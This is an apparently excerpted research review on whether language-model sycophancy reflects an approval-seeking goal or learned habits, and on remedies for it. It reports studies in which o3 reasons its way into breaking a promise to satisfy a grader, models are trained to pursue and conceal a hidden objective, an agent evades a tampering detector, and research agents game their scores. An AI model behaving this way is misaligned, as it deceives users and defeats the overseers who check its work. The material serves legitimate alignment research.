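The booking assistant that steered users away from a trip may have predicted that this would earn a better rating. Or it may have repeated a kind of reply that had earned good ratings before, without predicting anything. These two explanations would lead to different behavior if someone else became the judge, as in the case of the founder and the skeptical investor.

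Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, an evaluation or a monitor. When the grader is a person, reward-seeking means seeking approval. The definition covers models that value reward for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else, because both act alike while a grader is present. It excludes the circling boat, which scored highly without any concept of a score.

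### Why ordinary behavior cannot settle the question

When users reward honesty, a chatbot that aims to help and one that aims at a thumbs-up give the same assessments of users' plans, so testing them on more plans doesn't tell them apart. Flattery alone doesn't show that a chatbot aims at approval either, since it can also come from habit.

Comparing two nearly identical situations is more revealing. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had models sort a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore. In one version, a colleague's message recommended replacing the user's email assistant, which was the model's own job, and in the other it recommended replacing the assistant for Slack, a messaging program. A model that hides the first message more often than the second is protecting its own standing. But it might do so to avoid replacement, regardless of how it expects the user to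 judge it, so the test does not isolate a desire for good ratings.

A model's written reasoning sometimes seems to show directly whether it is aiming at approval. Højmark and colleagues describe a version of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for an odd number, while data in the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model wrote that it would satisfy the grader. On their tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Some of those actions therefore came without written reasoning about the grader, so reading transcripts would undercount them.

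Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much models reasoned before acting. Extra reasoning might make gaming more common if it is deliberate, but less common if it is a reflex that the model gets a chance to reconsider. All six models compared gamed their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although the difference was within the margin of error for three. However, two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting. More reasoning can also help a model find a loophole, whatever its aim, so these results are only weak evidence of deliberate gaming.

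### Habits that deceive without an aim to deceive

In the comments under DeepMind's 2022 review of AI catastrophe accounts, one reader asked why so many of those accounts involve a model that plans to deceive people. RLHF already rewards answers that mislead raters, so it can produce deception without a plan. The reader compared this to how people usually deceive each other. They first deceive themselves by seeing their own actions in a flattering light, then sincerely describe what they see. They also behave better when watched, often without thinking about it.

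A chatbot could learn a habit of this kind from ratings of its replies about business plans. If raters preferred replies that dwelt on a plan's strengths, training might reinforce whatever makes the model focus on strengths rather than costs. The chatbot would then praise a doomed plan without having weighed praise against honesty, and researchers who looked for an intention to deceive the user would find none.

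One of the review's authors, speaking personally, thought this was plausible but expected that researchers could still detect the deception. Even without anything like a conscious intention, the model would at some point compute some form of reason that the deceptive act was better than the honest one, and that reason would lead to the act. Researchers who could extract the reason could notice the deception.

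The reader replied that intelligence consists largely of ruling out poor options without evaluating them, so a model might never compute anything about the honest reply. Neither thought this objection was central. Another participant pointed out that people make different predictions when betting than when chatting, which suggests that even self-deception can be detected. The reader agreed that this was possible in principle, but thought researchers would have to look for something more general than thoughts about deceiving people.

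Their disagreement affects how to interpret a search that found nothing, such as the one on Wen and colleagues' programming model. If that model had only a habit that misled people, a detector for deliberate sabotage could easily miss it.

In other cases researchers have found signs that a model internally represents a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward during training. This representation is close to the kind of internal reason the review's author had in mind, because the model's behavior depended on it.

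### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues developed a test that does not rely on a model's written reasoning or require access to its internal activity. They change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior follows. To do this, they train two copies of the same model on made-up documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides. One set of documents says that the grader rewards a certain behavior and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. The measure is

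$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often a copy shows behavior $f$. In the first term, the grader $G$ rewards $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers the alternative. The second term swaps their preferences. A habit that ignores both authorities gives a gap of zero. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader.

Changing only a model's belief about the grader would leave its motive unclear. A model that learns that graders reward a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored one style, inferred that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted it. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

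Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. In one example, a model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. The documents also describe what the authorities prefer but not how any AI system responded, so the model has no described response to copy.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the measure could distinguish them. It could in most cases, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think that this model had learned its role poorly and that the original GPT-OSS already favored graders. Training still moved the measure toward users, but this check was the least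 successful of the three and the closest to ordinary sycophancy.

They then applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model needed a file-editing tool to finish a program, but to get access it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task.

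| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap was therefore 16 percentage points for the early version and 78 for the late one. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that graders reward finishing, so that belief did not make it less honest. The opposite belief made it keep its word far more often, even though the documents that taught it this belief also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have persisted after either set of documents.

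In one transcript, the late version noted that the leadership regarded a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran tests, that it would fail them if it was honest, and that it should make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was clear, but the difference between early and late versions also appeared in a second task, where the model had to falsify a report to succeed.

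The same trend appeared in matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap grew during the run whenever the grader was one of the two authorities. It changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or either of them against European law. If the later versions had only got better at absorbing documents, these other gaps should have grown too. But the increase was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on a set of real programming exercises and on tasks involving ethical dilemmas.

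The GPT-OSS model that Redwood Research trained to cheat had learned to edit the tests that checked its code. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents covered only coding style, not editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain the larger gap. The model had probably learned something more general about satisfying graders. Redwood also trained Kimi K2.5 to cheat, but its gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had also noticed that Kimi seemed to take in the training less strongly.

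These results mostly concern short programming tasks and automated graders. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular context. They suggest that a model might use rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning. The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task.

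The o3 experiments also tested cases where an automated grader rewarded behavior that users did not want, whereas a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings is graded by its users. A model that follows the grader in such cases is not flattering users. The results show that training can make a model's behavior depend on what it predicts will earn reward, which is an essential part of the goal view, but they do not show that chatbots flatter people for this reason.

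### A model trained to please its reward model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied a case closer to RLHF. They deliberately gave a model the goal of pleasing reward models, which they distinguish from repeating whatever reward models have scored highly. If a model learns that reward models score a new behavior highly, it will adopt that behavior only if it has the goal.

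Marks and colleagues first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. Training on the documents hardly changed the model's behavior. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning, and kept the other five out of this training.

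The model began to exploit the five held-out errors too, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. In a further test, it read several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered error in reward models, such as favoring text formatted as computer code. It then answered a question about a different article. The trained model tended to use the format that reward models supposedly favored. To check that it wasn't simply adopting any preference it read about, Marks and colleagues also tried articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The model adopted the reward models' preferences more often than those of other groups. Before the training on the 47 errors, this difference was close to zero.

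Learning 47 separate habits would not explain these results, because the model connected a fact it had read with a disposition it had learned and produced behavior that no one had rewarded. Marks and colleagues define an objective by this kind of consistency across new situations, so a model can have an objective in this sense without representing it internally.

They also trained the model to hide what it was doing, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and its training data. All three found the documents about reward models, which made up one in 10,000 of the training texts they received. One researcher took 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Another team succeeded without such tools. They wrote the start of the model's replies,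 let it continue, and searched the data for phrases that came up.

The fourth team could only talk to the model. After more than 70 hours of combined work, it had identified less than 15% of the quirks and had not found their cause. It could not rule out that developers had directly trained the model to show each quirk, because it could not see that the training data contained no examples of some of them. An outsider who sees only a chatbot's replies has the same difficulty telling whether it is pursuing a goal or repeating a set of learned habits.

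Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their model exploited held-out errors after learning from pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies, but models that only imitated high-scoring replies did not. Similar rewards can therefore produce either a general disposition or narrower habits, depending on how a model learns from them. After their model was trained to conceal its objective, it almost never admitted that objective under automated questioning.

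Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended films or urged people to vote. These acts have little in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. The feature was active on the documents as well. This suggests a shared mechanism. But in the original Llama model the same feature responded mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry, so it does not cleanly represent what reward models score highly.

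Both experiments show that developers can instill a goal of pleasing the grader, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF produces one. The researchers gave the model a list of the grader's errors, then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. When Marks and colleagues left out the documents, the model showed much less of this behavior, so explicit knowledge of the errors mattered. An ordinary chatbot may have been trained on real research about what raters prefer, but that information is scattered among many other texts. Neither experiment tested whether it would have the same effect.

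### Whether agreement and praise share a representation

If a general aim produces sycophancy, we might expect different kinds of sycophancy to look alike inside a model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviors: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers. For each behavior, the researchers averaged these numbers over examples with the behavior and over examples without it, then took the difference between the averages as a direction in the model's internal space.

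They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 17 percentage points across layers. The largest change in either of the other two behaviors averaged 1 point. They found a similar pattern in two other models, although steering praise in a small Llama model had larger side effects. The behaviors could also be steered separately on questions about common misconceptions, where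 Qwen3-30B went along with the user's misinformation in about half of its answers before any steering.

The two kinds of agreement can produce the same words, so the model evidently represented something besides the reply, possibly just whether the claim was true. If so, a model can endorse a claim while representing it as false, but this would not explain why it endorses the claim. On the arithmetic and simple facts used in the main experiment, Qwen3-30B almost never agreed with a false claim until the researchers steered it, so these tests show more about how to induce the behavior than about why it arises.

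Later work suggests that the internal structure of sycophancy varies. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that some models represent sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions more similarly than others do. According to *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), one form of sycophancy depends on a fairly identifiable set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, while two others are spread more widely through the model. A model's internal state could also resemble one form while its replies looked more like another.

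Separate directions inside a model do not always allow separate control. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that sycophantic and factual agreement were separable inside the model, but a steering direction calculated from both together did not appear to affect one more than the other. Shared components also do not necessarily indicate a common aim to deceive. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) discusses research by Pandey that found attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying. Pandey identified these heads by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones, so they probably track truth rather than deference to the user.

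Separate representations of agreement and praise fit a set of habits well, since training could have strengthened each independently, but they are also compatible with an aim of winning approval. An employee who wants a promotion may flatter the boss in one meeting and hide a mistake in the next, using different skills. An expectation about the boss that leads to both acts would distinguish the employee's aim from two habits. Research on sycophancy directions has mostly looked at the model's behaviors rather than at any expectation behind them. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) says that researchers still do not understand well how the internal changes made by later training produce sycophancy.

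### Results that would favor a goal or a set of habits

Researchers could adapt the contrastive method to a chatbot trained on founders' thumbs-up ratings. They would train two copies on documents stating that founders like praise, a panel of investors likes to see flaws named, and the developers want an honest assessment. The documents would differ only in whether founders' or investors' ratings determine the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copy trained to believe founders decide praises 80% of flawed plans. If the other copy praises 78%, the chatbot is probably repeating a habit. If it praises 15%, the chatbot's praise depends on who it thinks is grading, as we would expect if it aims to win approval. A rate of 50% would suggest some of each, since reward-seeking comes in degrees.

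A small difference would be evidence against an approval-seeking goal only if the second copy had adopted the new belief. Researchers could ask it who decides its reward, but Højmark and colleagues found that models may answer such questions correctly without using the belief in a task. A better check would be to give the same documents to a chatbot deliberately trained to seek approval. If its behavior changed and the ordinary chatbot's did not, the ordinary chatbot's praise would look much more like a habit.

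To rule out separate habits for founders and investors, researchers could borrow the audit's method of holding out some errors. The documents could mention an odd preference that no rater had rewarded, such as investors giving high marks to assessments that list a plan's competitors in alphabetical order. If the chatbot alphabetized only when it believed investors decided its reward, it would be using a belief about its judge.

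If researchers found where the model represents its predicted rating, they could then test whether that belief leads to flattery by suppressing the representation and measuring the effect on false agreement and praise. If both fell while the model's knowledge of business stayed intact, a shared prediction of approval would be the likely cause, even though the two behaviors have separate directions. If neither changed, the flattery would not depend on a predicted rating.

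## What each classification implies for mitigation, and how the remedies have fared

In 2018, Leike and colleagues distinguished two problems that call for different repairs. If a reward favors the wrong replies, developers need a more accurate reward, and if a system can interfere with its reward, they need a more secure one. If the ratings were accurate and secure but the model learned to pursue approval anyway, neither repair helps, and developers have to change the model's goal.

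An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did, because training compares policies only in the situations it includes. Leike and colleagues hoped that a good enough reward would be sufficient. They argued correctly that if any acceptable behavior exists, some reward function makes it the best policy, but this does not guarantee that training will find that policy.

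They also pointed out that a separate reward model helps with diagnosis, because developers can check it apart from the policy. A developer could have the reward model score both the praise for the doomed business plan and the warning about costs. If the praise scores higher, the reward needs fixing. If the warning scores higher but the chatbot still praises the plan, either training has not yet undone an older habit or the chatbot has learned something the reward did not favor. The developer could also look for interference by comparing ratings from the chatbot's users with ratings from people who have never used it.

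### Helping raters judge

A more accurate reward usually requires raters who know more. Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling*, in which a model trained on earlier feedback helps people evaluate the next model. An assistant that had learned to check unit costs could point out the flaw in the business plan before anyone rated the chatbot's reply.

OpenAI tried something similar with code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), training a model to critique programs. On programs with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Some of its critiques described bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to reject good work. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did.

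Leike and colleagues recognized that judging an answer is not always easier than producing it. For example, a bare yes or no is as hard to check as to work out. They thought that asking for an explanation would help, because people can usually evaluate an explanation more easily. But in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators who read the trained model's arguments did worse than chance, which is a reason not to rely on this remedy.

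In a debate, the rater also sees an opponent's explanation. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read in full. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without the debate. Language-model judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. Selecting more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, presumably because a persuasive debater is also better at exposing the other side's errors. The experiment did not test whether a chatbot trained on the judges' verdicts would mislead people less.

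Both methods supply missing knowledge, so they work best in the case of the made-up sales figures. They help much less with a founder who knows the plan is weak and wants encouragement. That founder could follow the debate, agree that the costs are too high, and still give praise a thumbs-up. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived would lower the reward for such praise even if the founder still preferred it, but only if something can detect that the praise endorses a falsehood.

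### Rating after the consequences

Developers can also delay the rating, because a user who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed asking for the rating only after the user has seen the outcome. Waiting months for real outcomes would be slow, so they used a method they call *hindsight simulation*, in which a language model simulates plausible outcomes and the evaluator sees them before rating.

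For chatbots trained as consultants on shopping, restaurants and online courses, ordinary training on immediate ratings produced chatbots that users liked but that served them badly. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome brought users' satisfaction much closer to how well the chatbot served them. In a study with human participants, people were better able to get what they wanted with the hindsight-trained chatbot and were also more satisfied with it, although it had trained only on simulated feedback.

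In the business plan example, delaying the ratings could raise the share of honest replies instead of lowering it. With immediate ratings and $\beta$ at 0.1, that share fell from 70% to 6%. Suppose users instead rate the four replies after watching a simulated year in which every customer costs them money, and approval is 0.8 for naming the flaw, 0.2 for praise, 0.1 for the made-up figures and 0.6 for the talk of boldness. Under the same formula, the share of honest replies rises from 70% to 98%.

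The 0.6 is a guess, and the result depends on it, because the founder giving the late rating is the same person the chatbot talked to. If the talk of boldness worked well enough, the founder may be bankrupt and still proud of having taken the risk. With an approval of 0.9, that reply's share goes from 10% to 28%, while praise and made-up figures almost vanish. Hindsight corrects the founder's mistaken forecast but cannot undo a change the chatbot has made to the standards the founder judges by.

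Simulated outcomes are also only as accurate as the simulator. Liang and colleagues prove that, in their model, the benefit survives even when the chatbot's own picture of the world is used to simulate the outcomes. But a founder's prospects are harder to simulate than a disappointing purchase, and a simulator that shared the chatbot's optimism would make its praise seem justified.

### Asking about an action the system did not take

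Channel remedies try to stop a system from benefiting from its influence on the feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) observe that an ordinary reinforcement learner gets feedback only on the action it has just taken. If that action corrupts the feedback, the learner never gets an accurate evaluation of it.

Their method separates the two. At each step the system independently draws two actions from its policy. It carries out the first and asks its supervisor about the second, the *query*. The supervisor rates how desirable the query would be, taking account of its long-term consequences, and training makes the query more or less likely accordingly. The first action may have corrupted that rating, but it had no more connection with this query than with any other.

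Under the paper's main assumption, the feedback the system receives is

$$\tilde{d} = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

Here $\delta(s,k)$ is the supervisor's true approval of query $k$ in state $s$, and $c_{s'}$ is an error that depends on the state $s'$ produced by the first action. Suppose a system can either work, with a true approval of 1, or press a button that adds 10 to whatever the supervisor reports, with a true approval of 0. It does each half the time. An ordinary learner receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press. With decoupling, the button has been pressed half the time whichever query the supervisor is judging. The reported approval therefore averages 1 + 5 = 6 for queries about working and 0 + 5 = 5 for queries about pressing, which preserves the true difference of 1.

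Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, the simulated world where an agent can move the blocks that record its reward. The agent had to collect small apples, then unlock a door to reach a large one. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
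| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval matched that rate. But much of the improvement came before decoupling, from training the agent to take the single action the supervisor most approved of. An agent trained that way still threw a block around if it came across one, but did not go looking for them. With a second version of the algorithm, tampering also fell, from 26% before decoupling to 12% after. The supervisor in these tests was a program derived from an agent that knew the true rewards, so its judgments were far better than a tired annotator's.

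The detector in the table caught every episode that contained tampering when tested on an agent it had not trained with. Uesato and colleagues then trained a new agent with the detector's verdict as a penalty. It eventually learned to shift both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling does not carry over well to chatbots, because its guarantee requires the error to be the same for every query, and persuasion shifts some ratings more than others. Suppose an unpersuaded founder rates a warning about costs at 0.4 and a speech about boldness at 0.3, but after hearing such a speech rates the warning at 0.2 and the speech at 0.9. If the chatbot sends each reply half the time and independently chooses which one to ask about, the warning averages 0.3 and the speech 0.6. Training then favors the speech, although an unpersuaded founder prefers the warning.

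A more basic difficulty is that a rater normally has to read a chatbot's reply to judge it, and having the reply read is the action. In REALab, by contrast, asking about an action does not perform it. If the supervisor is the founder, a flattering reply submitted only as a query still flatters them. Decoupled approval would cancel the effect of a good mood left over from another reply, since that mood raises every rating equally, but the plain compliment would keep its approval of 0.7.

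### Rewards from a conversation that did not happen

Everitt and colleagues discuss a different defense, based on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong. The designers choose a *safe policy*, one they trust not to influence people in ways they would object to. The system is then trained on the standard that users' feedback would have revealed if it had followed that policy:

$$R(S_t;\Theta_{\text{safe}})$$

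The system's real behavior can no longer affect the standard, because $\Theta_{\text{safe}}$ describes people in a world where that behavior never happened. The system would gain nothing by talking a founder into valuing boldness, since the founder's replies would still be scored by someone who judges plans by profit.

To use this defense, developers must choose a safe policy and have a good enough causal model to work out what people would have said under it. A company could approximate those answers by collecting ratings from people who have never used the chatbot. Saying nothing might qualify as a safe policy, but then the chatbot could be held permanently to what people thought before it taught them anything. The defense also doesn't improve the standard it protects from change. People who have never used the chatbot enjoy compliments too, and if $\Theta_{\text{safe}}$ includes that taste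 for praise, the chatbot will still praise the plan.

### Limiting optimization to one step

The agents that stopped looking for blocks to move had no reason to plan ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this idea for language models in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that arrive later, so a system can learn to accept a low reward now to set up a high one later. MONA instead trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the action looks for the future.

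In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the program's success could not reinforce the choice of tests, so the tests themselves had to look good to the overseer. The model did not learn to write easy tests, and the overseer did not have to detect the strategy to prevent it. MONA also prevented a two-step scheme for passing on hidden information and, in a gridworld, kept an agent from blocking the camera used to supervise it.

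In the founder's conversation, arguing for boldness earned 7.2 over ten replies and flattery earned 7.0, because three replies at 0.3 made seven at 0.9 possible. Under MONA, the first argument for boldness earns 0.3 and a compliment earns 0.7, so the chatbot flatters from the start.

So the remedy for one kind of influence can lead to another. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA does not address bad behavior that is rewarded within a single step, and most sycophancy is of this kind. The overseer's approval could correct for this. If a business expert adds 0.5 to the warning's reward because it will save the founder's money, the warning earns 0.9, more than the compliment. But this correction depends on the expert's judgment, and an overseer who likes compliments would add nothing to the warning's reward. MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate, such as a series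 of dull questions about costs that leads to a much better business.

### Changing what the model learns from a flawed reward

Goal remedies act on the model. Some leave a flawed reward in place and try to control what the model learns from it.

*Inoculation prompting* does this by asking for the bad behavior. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts, such as to treat the user's answer as correct, reward the model as before, and leave the instruction out at deployment. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in four settings. In one, the user in every training example proposed a correct answer to an arithmetic problem, and the model learned to endorse wrong answers too. Adding the instruction during training reduced this sycophancy, and the model still learned most of the arithmetic. Instructions that brought out the behavior more strongly before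 training worked better.

The usual explanation is that the instruction accounts for the behavior, so training puts less pressure on the model's general disposition to change. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes this as a competition between motives, in which inoculation can help aligned motivations earn nearly as much reward as reward-seeking. This answers part of Cotra's argument. An honest chatbot loses reward whenever raters favor flattery, but if the prompt asks for flattery, a chatbot can earn that reward by following instructions.

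MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used the same technique on models that were learning to cheat at coding. When the models were told that cheating was acceptable, they cheated just as much but misbehaved far less in unrelated tests. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalization. Inoculation also requires developers to know in advance which behavior the reward wrongly reinforces, and developers who know that could often correct the reward instead.

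*Consistency training* teaches a model to ignore cues that should not affect its answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added a cue, such as the user's preferred answer, and trained the model to answer as it had without the cue. A variant trained the model to reproduce its internal activity from the plain question rather than its words. Both methods reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by similar amounts. Because no human judges the answers, this training does not reward the model for pleasing a rater.

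*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* found the opposite effect, with consistency training amplifying sycophancy. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on which answer the model is trained to match. An answer given before the user expressed a hope is a reasonable target, but if the model already tends to agree, consistency training can spread that tendency. For the founder, the plain question would ask the chatbot to assess the plan as though a stranger had written it. Training the chatbot to match that answer would help only if the answer names the flaw.

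Researchers can also intervene on the internal directions that accompany a behavior. *Persona Vectors* (2025) extracts such a direction for sycophancy in two small open models. Subtracting it while the model writes reduces sycophancy, but strong steering also lowers general ability. The paper found that *adding* the direction during training often works better. This follows the same logic as inoculation, but uses a vector instead of an instruction. The model doesn't have to shift toward sycophancy to fit the training data, so once the researchers remove the vector, it is less sycophantic than if they had trained it without one.

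Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement with false claims and praise lie along separate directions in a model's activations, which limits what steering can achieve. A developer who suppressed the agreement would probably not reduce the model's compliments to users.

### An automated search for fixes

The largest recent test of such methods had AI systems do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten alignment failures in a small open model, one at a time. One of the ten was sycophancy, defined as caving to a user's stated belief. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes. It then saw all the other agents' scores before trying again, and this cycle continued for up to 48 hours.

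The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that goes from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents maximized the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve. A method also had to preserve performance in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following.

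For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 technique that used synthetic examples. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model. For each of the ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The method chosen for further tests kept its gains on larger models.

The agents also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because people had up to eight hours and one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

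The improvement on sycophancy was partial. In runs that tested which parts of the system mattered, the full version closed 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another. When Chen and colleagues required more novel methods, the winning method did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse in an open-ended audit, in which another model holds conversations designed to bring out bad behavior. Evidently, a method can improve results on sycophancy tests without making a model better at resisting users.

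Monitoring caught agents gaming their own objective in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. One agent noticed that a sycophancy benchmark stated wrong beliefs inside its questions, and planned to pass this off as a generic pattern. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt.

They then had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Because reducing one failure can worsen another, Sonnet 5 had to address all ten failures together. After about 60 hours, its best set of about 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. If that training rewarded approval, it would restore the pressure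 that produced the sycophancy.

These methods treat sycophancy as a behavior, so they can be used even when its cause is uncertain. For the same reason, their success does not reveal the cause. A model would score well whether it had lost the habit of caving or had learned that firm answers to this kind of question are rewarded. In Anthropic's curriculum experiment, some of the tampering remained after retraining against sycophancy, and the same doubt applies to what the model learned.

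### Where the wrong diagnosis does harm

A remedy for the wrong fault can do harm as well as waste effort. More varied training is the standard remedy for goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues recommended it because variety helps an agent learn to distinguish the reward from things that merely accompany it, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

Højmark and colleagues argue that training on a wider range of tasks may not penalize approval-seeking, because a model loses no reward by seeking approval when approval is the reward.

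More varied training may even encourage models to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, and seeking reward is such a strategy. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training attempts. If they are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, a habit specific to one kind can be reinforced in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, that number falls to 10. Working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000 attempts either way.

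*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, enough training diversity lets it dominate by the end, and the diversity needed rises in a regular way as the starting rate falls. This prediction still needs testing on large models. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 fits it, but Højmark and colleagues did not vary training diversity. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated their method on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect, so reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

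Varying the training data remains a sensible remedy when pursuing the unwanted goal loses reward in the new cases. A developer who suspects that a chatbot has a habit of agreeing with users could add many conversations in which the rater is an expert who dislikes agreement, which would weaken the habit. But if the chatbot already aims at approval, the same conversations would teach it to identify experts.

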